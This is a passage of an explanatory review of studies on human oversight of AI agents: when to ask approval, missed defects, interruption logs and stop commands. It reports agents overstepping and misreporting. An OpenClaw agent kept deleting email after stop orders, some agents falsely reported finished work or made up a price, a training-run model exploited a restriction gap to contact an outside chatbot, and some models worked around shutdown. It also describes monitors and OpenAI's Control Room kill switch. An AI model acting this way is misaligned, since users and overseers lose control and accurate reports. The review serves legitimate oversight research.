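An agent could ask for approval at a few chosen points, rather than only once at the start or before every command. A 2025 study that Ou summarises on his blog treated the timing of these requests as a scheduling problem. The person confirms the agent's work, diagnoses and corrects any error, and has the agent redo what followed, and the aim is to find the schedule that takes the least time. Asking at intermediate points, where actions would become irreversible, cut the time people needed by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it.

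A simple case shows where such a saving comes from. Suppose a task has 12 actions of 10 seconds each, and each action has a 5% chance of going wrong. The user checks the work after every k actions, which takes her 15 seconds, and if anything is wrong the agent repeats all k. On average the task takes

(12 ÷ k) × (10k + 15) ÷ 0.95ᵏ seconds

| Actions between checks | Average time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 316 s |
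| 2 | 233 s |
| 4 | 203 s |
| 6 | 204 s |
| 12 | 250 s |

It is about right for users to check an agent's work after every four or six actions, and the exact number hardly matters. Checking every action wastes the user's time, while the agent's time is wasted if the user checks only at the end.

This calculation assumes that she finds every error when she checks. If she is more like Anthropic's testers, a check takes nearly as long and finds little. The calculation also counts only time. An agent should ask before it sends the landlord a reply, even if asking slows the job, because she can't have it redo that step.

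### Defects that nothing announces

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people find errors when they check an agent's work. They had 36 people each use a coding agent to write six short programs. All the participants could program in Python, and most rated themselves as intermediate. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a visible defect, which made an automatic check fail and display a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning the code passed the check but broke one of the written requirements.

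The researchers told participants beforehand that the check covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code. Participants moved on when the check had passed and they were satisfied, so they could take longer over a task.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They had little trouble with visible defects, but the experiment nearly guaranteed this because nobody could submit a program until the check passed. This suggests that people respond to a persistent warning that identifies the fault, but most of a real agent's errors come without one.

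One program had to add up what each member of a club owed. The agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero. Running the example supplied with the task would not reveal it, and neither would asking the agent to "check" its code.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got with each silent defect:

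| Stage reached | Tasks | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Had a silent defect | 71 | |
| Tested a relevant risk | 40 | 56% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 87% |

People fixed two more defects without going through these stages. The weakest stage was deciding what to test. If everyone had tested a relevant risk and then done as well as those who did, the share of defects fixed through these stages would have risen from 37% to 65%. Perfecting all the later stages would have raised it only to 56%. People did more than the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 tasks, so lack of effort alone doesn't explain the missed defects, but many of them repeated a test that couldn't have failed.

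In 79% of the cases where people missed a defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at least when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness almost a point higher for the one they caught. An agent could therefore learn more by asking "did you check this as carefully as usual?" than by asking "are you sure?"

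How busy the person seems would be a less useful signal for the software. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 5.8 on the others, and they spent more of that time not typing (62% compared with 43%). Software that treated a lack of typing as inattention would have interrupted people when they were thinking hardest.

The share of silent defects that people fixed rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. There were only six beginners, who fixed two defects out of twelve, so their true rate could easily be much higher or lower. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This fits the earlier distinction between the two kinds of non-expert, because knowing the subject, in this case code, helped more than being used to the tool.

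People did best on the refund error, fixing it in 9 of 12 attempts. A club treasurer who can't read Python might still have caught it, since she knows that a charge and an equal refund should cancel out. People did worst on a timetable program that wrongly merged two classes when one ended exactly as the next began, which only one person in 12 fixed. The 39% is an average over six defects, and a different six could have produced a very different figure.

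People seemed to be more alert for a short time after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but 1 of the 11 that came after an intervening task with correct code. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as a hint, because only six people contributed to the second figure and the tasks in the two groups differed. The pattern is consistent with the drivers who saw their car drift out of its lane and then hit the bag 15 minutes later.

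After three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Practice probably explains some of the increase, but one participant also said that failing a task they had felt sure of "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". People using agents at home rarely get such feedback, because they learn of a silent error only if it causes trouble later.

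### Clearer reports and misplaced confidence

Agents that browse the web usually keep a running account of their steps, with screenshots, so that people can check their work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, that tested whether these accounts help and whether better ones would help more. The participants in the first two studies worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

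In the first study, people ran three tasks at once with the agent Magentic-UI. They could edit its plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. The researchers picked tasks that sometimes caused errors instead of planting errors themselves. Participants had an hour for the whole session, and some attempts ran out of time.

Participants working with the agent got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve calculations of how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and made one up. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In the wrong pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the basket, though the browser showed only two.

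Participants had to divide their attention among the three tasks, and returning to one was laborious. They complained that the accounts were long and repetitive. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said this rather defeated the point, but decided to trust it anyway.

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants imagined returning to a finished task, then judged whether the agent's answer was correct. Two-thirds of these answers were wrong.

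| Summary | Right about wrong answers | Right about all answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 s |
| Text with links | 52% | 63% | 390 s |
| Checklist and assumptions | 65% | 77% | 525 s |

Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People also spent longest with the checklist, partly because they kept going back to the full account for context. Several people who accepted wrong answers wrote that the agent's steps looked logical or resembled what they would have done themselves. A flowchart makes it easy to see that an approach is sensible, but it is little help in checking whether the agent read the right number off the page.

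The list of assumptions addressed a different weakness. The agent had assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents pay less, and a person checking only the steps would have no reason to question that. An inbox agent could likewise tell its user, "I assumed that anything with an unsubscribe link is advertising", and she could correct the assumption in a few words.

The third study combined the lessons of the first two into a working interface that set out the requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.65). Accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). Twelve people are too few to rule out a useful improvement in accuracy, but the study gives no good reason to expect one.

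People who missed an error were also 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the agent's answer with the new interface. A clearer report can therefore make overseers faster and more satisfied without making them more accurate, and can make them less likely to check again. Asking users whether they like the new design would not reveal these problems.

Participants also wanted commands they didn't have. When the agent asked them to approve an action, some wanted to suggest an alternative rather than just accept or refuse. Others wanted to go back to the step where the agent went wrong, change it and let the agent continue from there, which combines reversing with redirecting. Their goals shifted as they watched. One person in effect asked for six tuna recipes, got five, and decided that five were enough.

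### Stopping an agent to be safe

A stop command can protect overseers who use it freely, even if they don't fully understand the danger. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studies people supervising agents on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that push visitors towards choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for a paid extra. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the trick when supervising an agent.

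They managed this largely by being cautious, often ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll down a page. In signal detection terms, their criterion for stopping was low, and it isn't clear that they were any better at telling real problems from harmless surprises. Abandoning a purchase avoids the hidden fee, but the person also doesn't get the shoes. Stopping early may still be the best policy for someone who can't judge a website well, as long as they can easily start again.

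The screen showed the agent's written plan beside the live browser, which made the agent harder to watch. Eight participants said they switched between the two and missed actions because the page changed so quickly. Highlighting what the agent was about to click would partly solve this problem, much as the robot with mirror images in its eyes showed people where to look.

One of the commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator, asked for confirmation before sensitive actions such as placing an order. Participants were more annoyed that it chose among several acceptable products without consulting them. By the time it requested approval, they could only accept or refuse its choice. Asking earlier, while the options are still on the screen, would let a person redirect the agent by picking the one they want.

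### Pressing stop and recognising an error

These experiments measured different things. Anthropic's testers had to refuse a command, and the people on the websites with dark patterns had to end a task, so both studies measured something close to a stop. Chen and colleagues measured whether people corrected a live agent. Guo and colleagues recorded pauses and takeovers, but not when people should have stepped in. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* could ask the agent for a change or edit the code themselves, which mixes redirecting with taking over.

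In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people only judged whether a finished answer was right. Supervising a running agent also requires choosing a command and giving it in time, so their success rates are best read as an upper limit on how well the same people would do that. The limit may not hold for other kinds of error, or when people can watch the agent work, which helps some of them notice trouble.

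The main results of these studies don't cover how well people use undo, and few report how often people stopped an agent that was doing fine. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment designed to measure both misses and false stops. Each participant dealt with 18 actions by an assistant, 11 of which the task required and 7 of which went too far.

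Afterwards, participants reviewed the actions that had gone ahead and marked each as "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". This step matters because an action can exceed what a task needs without bothering the person whose task it is. For example, if the woman's agent unsubscribes her from a newsletter she never reads, a researcher might count that as an action she failed to stop, even though she is glad it happened.

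## Usage logs and user reports from deployed agents

Most participants in those experiments knew they were being studied. Usage logs record what happens when people use agents for their own work, and they cover far more people than any experiment. But nobody planted errors in that work, so the logs don't identify which actions users should have stopped. Nearly all the published logs come from coding agents, and many users of those agents are programmers.

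### How often people interrupt a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It measures how often users interrupt a turn, which begins when the agent starts on a request and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%.

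New users had less need to stop the agent, which may make them seem worse at it. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the setting, so users could refuse a bad command before it ran. Newer users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Suppose 10 of every 100 turns contain a harmful action. A new user refuses six of these actions when the agent asks for approval, and interrupts one that she approved by mistake. An experienced user, who has switched off approval requests, interrupts five. The new user stops more harmful actions, seven rather than five, but she interrupts only 1% of turns while the experienced user interrupts 5%.

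The change in approvals probably doesn't explain the whole increase, though. Suppose people interrupted a fixed share of turns, a, in sessions without approvals and another fixed share, m, in all other sessions. If every session had the same number of turns, then

0.2a + 0.8m = 5%

0.4a + 0.6m = 9%

The solution is a = 21% and m = 1%. Such a wide gap seems unlikely, so experienced users probably differ in other ways too. Anthropic suggests that they may watch more actively and know better when to step in, or may take on harder tasks that need more input.

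Users who reached 750 sessions are also an unusual group. The analysis covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so these users would have needed about five sessions a day. People who use an agent that much may have supervised it differently from the start.

Many interruptions had nothing to do with mistakes. Anthropic had its own model sort a sample of 500,000 by their cause:

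- In 32%, the person supplied missing technical context or a correction.
- In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.
- In 7%, the person had received enough help to carry on alone.
- In another 7%, the person wanted to take the next step themselves.
- In 5%, the person changed the requirements.

At least 19% of the interruptions therefore came from people who had what they needed, wanted to take over or had changed their minds.

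Since these figures were collected, Anthropic has made automatic checking the default. On 22 October, it announced that it would extend this checking to most of its Claude apps the following week. Even under the old default, many people bypassed the approval requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with them switched off. People who start using the agent today will see far fewer requests, so comparing their interruption rate with the 5% from February would be misleading.

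### Novices and abandoned sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks at what happens after an agent runs into trouble. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model rated the person's expertise on a five-point scale from each session's transcript.

"Novice" here means new to the task, not new to computers or to Claude Code. A senior engineer asking her first question about a programming language would count as a beginner, while an accountant who had never used the language could count as an expert if he knew exactly which accounting rules the program had to enforce.

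The model also identified sessions with problems, such as a failed test, repeated attempts at the same thing or a frustrated user. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Novices at least partly succeeded in 60%, while people rated intermediate or higher did so in about 80%.

A person's occupation made much less difference. Across all sessions, people in software jobs achieved success that the model could verify, for instance through a passing test, about 30% of the time, compared with about 26% for people in other jobs. Among sessions that produced code, 89% of those run by software workers were at least partly successful, compared with 88% of those run by others. This supports the earlier distinction between technical and subject knowledge, since understanding the task seems to have mattered more than being a programmer.

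However, the link between expertise and recovery partly reflects how expertise was rated. The model rated expertise partly by whether the person tended to correct the agent or the agent tended to correct the person, so someone who failed to correct the agent may have received a lower rating. The model also judged success from the same transcript, and Anthropic couldn't check whether people later used the code.

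The 19% also does not measure how often novices failed to stop an agent. A session counted as abandoned if the model classified it as a failure and the agent had written no code. This definition includes people who sensibly gave up and excludes people who accepted broken code without realising it.

The groups also got stuck on different problems. Experts ran into trouble less often, and the estimated value of the work in sessions with trouble roughly doubled from the lowest expertise level to the highest. Anthropic compared sessions of similar type and value to account for this, but tasks of equal value can still differ in difficulty.

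Interruptions per turn can also mislead because people who interrupt more often per turn may interrupt less often per action. In the June study, each instruction from a novice led to about 5 actions by the agent, while each instruction from an expert led to about 12. If the new and experienced users in the February study had differed in the same way, new users would have interrupted 1 time per 100 actions and experienced users 0.75 times. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, because experience with Claude Code isn't the same as expertise in a task.

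### Corrections after the agent has finished

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had chosen to publish their work with coding agents. These people interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. Much more often, they let it finish and then objected. About 46% of turns led to one of three kinds of pushback:

- A correction redirects the agent, as in "you changed the wrong file".
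- A rejection refuses or reverses its work without offering an alternative, as in "undo that".
- A failure report tells it that something doesn't work.

In one session, a developer asked an agent to update a README file, the page that introduces a software project, but the agent began running installation commands. The developer interrupted it and repeated the request word for word. The mistake was easy to see, and the developer didn't have to work out its cause or think of a better instruction.

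Interruptions may be rarer than pushback because there is little time for them. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 20 seconds in this collection, so the agent had often finished before a person could read what it was doing. Waiting also does little harm if the code is easy to throw away. Before committing code (saving it to the project's history), people deleted about 30% of what the agents had written, which they could do without giving the agent any command. But when an agent sends emails, an objection at the end of the turn can't stop the ones already sent.

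People also seemed especially likely to interrupt when the agent had finished planning and was about to start work. The step that ends planning made up 0.1% of the agents' actions but was the last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns. This fits the earlier finding that people reject plans far more often than single commands.

The interruption rate is more reliable than the pushback rate because the software records interruptions directly. A model identified the pushback, and it agreed with human judges on only 79 of 100 test prompts about whether a message was pushback at all. "Correction" also includes people changing their minds, so agents did not necessarily make mistakes in 46% of their turns.

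The two sets of logs differ on whether the agent asks for help more often than people interrupt it. In its February analysis, Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, particularly on complex tasks. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the agent asked in about 3% of turns, while people interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The users and tasks differed, so each result could be right for its own group. Designers therefore can't assume that an agent will ask before it goes wrong.

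SWE-chat is missing some of the strongest rejections because its logging tool publishes a session only when the developer commits code. If she throws everything away, the session isn't published. Baumann and colleagues had a model rate each session's success, and the average was 73 out of 100. If the missing sessions made up 20% of all sessions and deserved a score of zero, the average would be 59.

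A success score can also penalise good supervision. In the 50 lowest-scoring sessions, people commonly interrupted the agent and ended the session before it produced anything useful. A session in which someone stopped an agent just before it deleted a database could score low for the same reason.

### The stops nobody gave

An interruption log combines correct stops with false ones, and it leaves out misses. Suppose two people each supervise an agent for 100 turns:

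| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with a harmful action | 10 | 30 |
| Harmful turns interrupted | 8 | 8 |
| Safe turns interrupted | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful turns missed | 2 | 22 |

Each log contains nine interruptions. The first person caught 80% of the harmful turns and the second caught 27%, but finding this out requires examining the 91 turns each person let run.

A company could check a random sample of uninterrupted turns. If 1% of them contained a harmful action, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one such turn. The reviewer would still have to recognise the harmful action, and even the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* missed most of the silent defects.

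Automatic checks of finished work can find some problems that users missed. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on projects before and after each commit. Where the agent had written nearly all the code, the scanner found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 where people had written all of it. Any weakness in the agent's code had got past the person who committed it. The weaknesses varied in seriousness, and a third were flagged under a single rule about how projects refer to outside tools. An inbox agent is harder to check this way because a scanner can't detect which deleted messages the user wanted to keep.

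Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used a model to check them for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a database that a business was using. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where people approved actions themselves, and in 2.4% of those where an automatic program checked the actions instead.

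These figures show that some harmful actions got through despite human approval, but not how often this happens in ordinary use, because the safety systems had already selected suspicious sessions. People also chose which kind of checking to use, and may have chosen differently for risky work. Anthropic again had a commercial interest in the result. More independent work may follow, since Anthropic has let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analyse about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026.

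### What users notice and remember

People can describe problems that never led them to press a button. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect. A model identified 4,367 posts describing at least one such failure, and the researchers sorted the failures into 23 types.

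The most common complaint, at 15% of the failures, was that the agent kept running without making progress. In another 13% it ignored an explicit instruction, and in 12% it departed from the expected course, for instance by abandoning a plan the user had approved. In 10% it misreported what it had done. One agent reported that it had finished all 15 files, but the user found one unfinished.

Reddit posts are a poor guide to how common these failures are, because people tend to post about whatever annoyed or surprised them. The researchers therefore also surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents. Each person read short scenarios about five types of failure, said whether they had experienced each type, and rated how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice.

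People rated the more severe types of failure as harder to notice. If they are right, an overseer's d′ is lowest for the most severe failures. Her overall detection rate would then overstate how much harm she prevents, as in the earlier example of an overseer who missed the most damaging mistake.

These ratings are opinions rather than tests of what people notice, and only 14 to 17 people rated each type. The participants were also far from typical non-experts, since about 45% worked in software engineering and 32% in research. Non-experts might find the same failures harder to notice, but the survey can't show this.

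People who had experienced a type of failure rated it as easier to notice than did people who only thought it plausible. Experience may have taught them what to look for. But people who had the failure without noticing it would have answered that they hadn't experienced it, and that alone would produce the same pattern.

Undetected failures also make it hard to tell which types are rare. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but only one of 14 knew of an agent exposing private information. Unlike flattery, which appears on the screen, a leak may leave no sign that the user can see.

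User reports are also limited by what people remember. Before they saw any scenarios, participants described a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 of the 73 gave a specific example of a delegation failure. Their answers covered 14 of the 23 types, and nobody mentioned flattery. The types people recalled unprompted had almost no relation to the types they later said they had experienced. A company that asks its users "has anything gone wrong?" will therefore hear about fewer kinds of failure than one that shows them examples.

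### What timely intervention needed in a biology laboratory

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh report fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there gave agents ordinary research tasks, then examined the results and the records of how the agents had done the work.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. Its answer was close enough to correct to pass the laboratory's test, and the researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed its steps.

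Suppose three flies speed up by 1, 4 and 7 millimetres per second when a light comes on. The average is 4, so an agent that looks only at the second fly gets the right answer by luck. If it looks only at the first fly in the next experiment, it will report 1. Someone who checks only the final number would approve the agent's method after the first experiment and have no reason to stop the agent from using it again.

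In another task, an agent had to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging through the air at each moment of its walk. The project's lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, could quickly check for problems before the agent labeled anything by plotting the positions of the fly's left and right legs as two lines. The legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something has already gone wrong.

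This check is useful because it comes early, takes only a glance and requires no knowledge of the agent's code, though the user must know how flies walk. It also misses smaller errors. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The legs in the plot still alternate, and the program runs without an error message.

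Reading everything the agent does would be a poor substitute for such a check. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading those messages would take about half an hour at 240 words a minute.

Passi and Singh argue that to intervene in time, an overseer must also know what the agent can and can't do, see the relevant part of its work, and have enough control to change it. In their view, developers too often add a pause button or an approval request and neglect the first two requirements. A pause button would not have helped Ryo's team with the substituted fly, because nothing in the result gave them a reason to press it.

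The fieldwork doesn't measure how reliably anyone stops an agent. The team knew the subject well and usually examined the agents' work after it was finished. But a check like Ryo's could still help the woman with the inbox. Before deleting anything, the agent could show her a list of messages from people she has written to. She would spot her landlord's name without reading 4,000 entries. The list would miss a fraud warning from her bank, because she has never written to the address that sends it.

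## Whether agents act on the command: tests and case reports

A check like Ryo's helps a person notice a problem early, but the agent has to carry out the last of the five steps, which is acting on the command. If it doesn't, it makes no difference how quickly or wisely the overseer gave the command.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, reported on X that an agent called OpenClaw had begun deleting her email, although she had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through ordinary chat apps. Yue used her phone to send it several orders to stop, but it kept deleting messages until she ran to the computer and ended the program.

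Yue noticed the deletions, judged them wrong, chose a suitable command and gave it while there were still messages to save, but the agent did not act on it. Because she is an AI professional, her case is weak evidence of how a non-expert would cope, though a non-expert would probably have done worse. Yue knew that the program was running on another machine and how to end it. Someone who knew only the chat window might have kept typing "stop".

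### Where a correct command gets lost

Suppose the woman with the inbox types "stop" at the right moment. Her command can still fail in several ways:

- It waits in a queue. The agent is working through a batch of 50 deletions and won't process new messages until the batch is finished.
- It reaches one process but not others. The agent has started a helper program to sort newsletters, and her message goes only to the agent she is chatting with.
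- The model treats it as a suggestion. It replies that it will stop after this folder, and finishes the folder.
- It drops out of the agent's working memory. The agent stops, moves on to another job, and an hour later starts deleting again.
- It halts the model while a tool keeps running. The model has already told the mail server to delete everything older than two years, and the server carries on.

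Yue blamed a memory failure. She said her inbox was so large that the software had to condense the agent's history to make room, and the condensed version left out her instruction to wait for approval. That would explain why the agent didn't ask before deleting, but not why it didn't obey her orders to stop, which were the newest messages in the conversation. The orders may have been waiting in a queue, but that is a guess.

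Long jobs make memory failures more likely. An agent handling 4,000 messages of 300 words each would have to read 1.2 million words, more than many models can hold at once. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that appeared when the company tested a model trained for long-running tasks. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and says that training them to remember helped the model stay within its instructions for longer.

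The company also added a monitor that reviews the whole run for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. This protects users whose instructions the model has lost, but they still have to decide whether the alarm is false.

### Typed stops and enforced stops

A model interprets a typed stop command like any other text. With an enforced stop, the software around the model blocks its next action, whatever the model outputs. The emergency stop on an industrial robot is enforced, since no other instruction can override it. Users may not be able to tell which kind they have, because a square button in a chat window could either send the model a message or block its actions. Some tests have also found models working around attempts to shut them down, which is another reason to enforce stops outside the model.

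In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, an enforced stop for its own research. Every research job gets an identifying number. Before a model generates any output for a job, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Once someone orders the job to stop, the software refuses its requests.

OpenAI says a job can keep making progress for up to 35 seconds after the order to stop, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The delay arises because the software stores permissions for a short time instead of checking them for every request, so a job can keep using a stored permission until it expires. OpenAI says it is trying to reduce the delay to zero. An inbox agent that acts every 3 seconds could take 11 more actions in 35 seconds.

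When Control Room cuts off a model, the program using it may keep running but can't get more output, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. This stops the model from making new decisions. It presumably doesn't halt a script the model has already written and started, so the last failure on the list above remains possible.

If OpenAI's Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests until it is working again, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report. This rule already covered research on the most advanced models when OpenAI made the announcement, and the company planned to extend it to the rest within days. As with a dead-man switch, a fault in the safety system causes needless stops, which are much easier to put right than a run that nobody can halt.

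A faster switch doesn't help when people are unsure whether to use it, as an incident in September showed. A model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as expected. NDTV quotes OpenAI as saying that this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Someone shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later.

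The 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives an order. If the staff had spent the same two and a half hours deciding whether to give one, Control Room would have made almost no difference. The Insider reports that a monitoring model can now give the order itself. This removes that delay, but the stop then depends on the model's judgement. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published independent tests of the system or figures on how many false alerts have led to a stop.

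Control Room covers OpenAI's internal research, and its users are specialists. The woman whose emails were being deleted may have a cruder equivalent, because many email accounts let their owner withdraw a program's access. The agent's next request to the account would then fail, however the model had interpreted her messages. But she would have to know that the setting exists and find it while the deletions continued. A designer could put the same control beside the chat window and label it "stop".

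### Cars and robots that keep moving

A passenger in a driverless taxi may have even less control than someone with a chat window. In January 2025, CBS News reported that a Waymo taxi carrying Mike Johns, a technology entrepreneur, kept circling a car park in Arizona instead of taking him to the airport. He phoned the company's support line from the back seat, and the car continued to circle while he talked.

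Johns readily noticed the problem and judged that something was wrong. The failure came after he decided to act, because his request went to a person on the telephone who then had to act on it. The failure was in choosing a command if he never tried a control that would have made the car pull over, and in the car's response if he tried one and it did nothing. Either way, a passenger who depends on a remote overseer is exposed to that person's delays and mistakes as well as the car's.

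Voice commands can reach a machine directly, but the machine still has to interpret them. *HODAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how humanoid robots respond when someone changes a request while the robot is moving. The paper compared its own system, also called HODAgent, with ReAct, a common agent design that chooses each step from the latest request, what the robot observes and the result of its last action.

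In one simulated episode, a language model played a visitor who asked a robot to lead the way to a sofa and then to the entrance of a reception hall. On the way to the entrance, the visitor told the robot to stop at once and not continue until asked. With HODAgent controlling it, the robot cancelled the movement and waited. With ReAct, it kept walking to the entrance and only then confirmed that it had stopped.

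ReAct passed the assessment of the physical task because the robot had visited both places and given a final report. It failed a separate assessment of service, which covered whether the robot had respected the interruption. A test that recorded only whether the robot reached its targets would have counted this episode as a complete success. Benchmarks that score agents only on finished tasks also miss such failures, and may even reward an agent for ignoring a stop.

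In 164 simulated cases, HODAgent passed both assessments 84.8% of the time with one underlying model and 91.5% with another. ReAct's pass rates were 75.0% and 72.6%, respectively. Only 15 of the cases included an interruption during movement, so these scores are weak evidence about stopping. The service judge was a language model from the same family as those that controlled the robots.

Chen and colleagues then ran HODAgent on a real humanoid, the Unitree G1. The robot halted and recovered its balance in 9 of 10 trials, but handled a spoken correction during movement in only 6 of 10. These rates are very uncertain with so few trials, and a robot that halts only 60% of the time would occasionally halt in 9 of 10. The gap is plausible, though, because a correction requires the robot to stop or finish its current movement safely and then continue with a revised plan.

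In another episode, a user sent the robot to find a man in black and wave to him. As it came closer, the man said "Stop approaching me!" The robot began another 0.3-metre move 1.46 seconds later, then stopped. One part of the system was still interpreting his words while another carried on with the old plan. The robot's delay was much longer than the roughly half a second people took to react in the Japanese robot-arm experiment.

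HODAgent relies on a language model to interpret a spoken stop command. Its published instructions tell the model to choose one of four responses to whatever the robot hears: answer, start a plan, interrupt the current plan, or ignore it. The instructions reserve "interrupt" for stopping a task in progress. In the episode with the man in black, the model started a new plan whose goal was to stop moving. That worked, but the model could also have chosen "ignore". The robot's microphone also didn't always pick up speech accurately, so a person standing near a humanoid would be safer with a physical stop button as well.

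The robot did at least obey a bystander who had not given it the task. Letting bystanders stop a robot is sensible, since a person in its path may know nothing about it and have no other way to intervene.

### Changing the instructions halfway

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of redirecting. It gave six language models, acting as web agents, 165 tasks on copies of websites, including an online shop, a forum and a map. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the six models tested, wrote a flawed version of each request and a follow-up message correcting it. The agent received the follow-up about 60% of the way through the run it would otherwise have completed.

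The follow-up messages came in three kinds. An addition supplied a missing detail, a revision corrected a mistake, and a retraction withdrew an unnecessary requirement. The paper's counts of successful runs give these success rates:

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 37% | 38% |
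| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 26% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 26% | 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% | 18% | 19% |

(The paper's appendix describes two of its categories the wrong way round for revisions and retractions. These figures follow the main text.)

The messages clearly had an effect. Agents that never received them succeeded at most 5% of the time for revisions, 8% to 13% for additions, and 13% to 30% for retractions. The retraction figures suggest that some of the withdrawn requirements can't have made much difference to the answer. Most agents that succeeded after a message did so within about ten actions.

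Even the best model failed nearly half of the tasks, but it would have failed some of them anyway, so its failure rate doesn't show how often it ignored the messages. To measure the effect of changing the instructions, the researchers would need to give the same agents the complete, correct request from the start. If Opus succeeded in 60% of those runs, changing the instructions halfway would have lowered its success rate by only about 5 percentage points. If it succeeded in 90%, the drop would have been about 35 points.

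In one failed run, a user asked how much longer it takes to walk than to drive to a university, then added that the trip should start from Randyland, an art museum in Pittsburgh. The agent acknowledged the new starting point but left the old one in the map's "From" box, so its answer was about the wrong journey. A user who saw only the acknowledgement would reasonably think the correction had worked.

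The inbox agent might likewise reply "I'll only delete mail from companies" while a filter it set up earlier keeps deleting mail from everyone. A list of what had changed, such as the old filter crossed out with the new one beneath it, would help the user more than a polite confirmation.

Zou and colleagues also interrupted agents with up to three messages in one task. Opus succeeded in about 5% of these tasks with no messages and 42% with all three. DeepSeek's success rate fell slightly with the third message, from 21.2% to 20.6%. Each message contained information the task required, so the general improvement doesn't show that people should interrupt more often.

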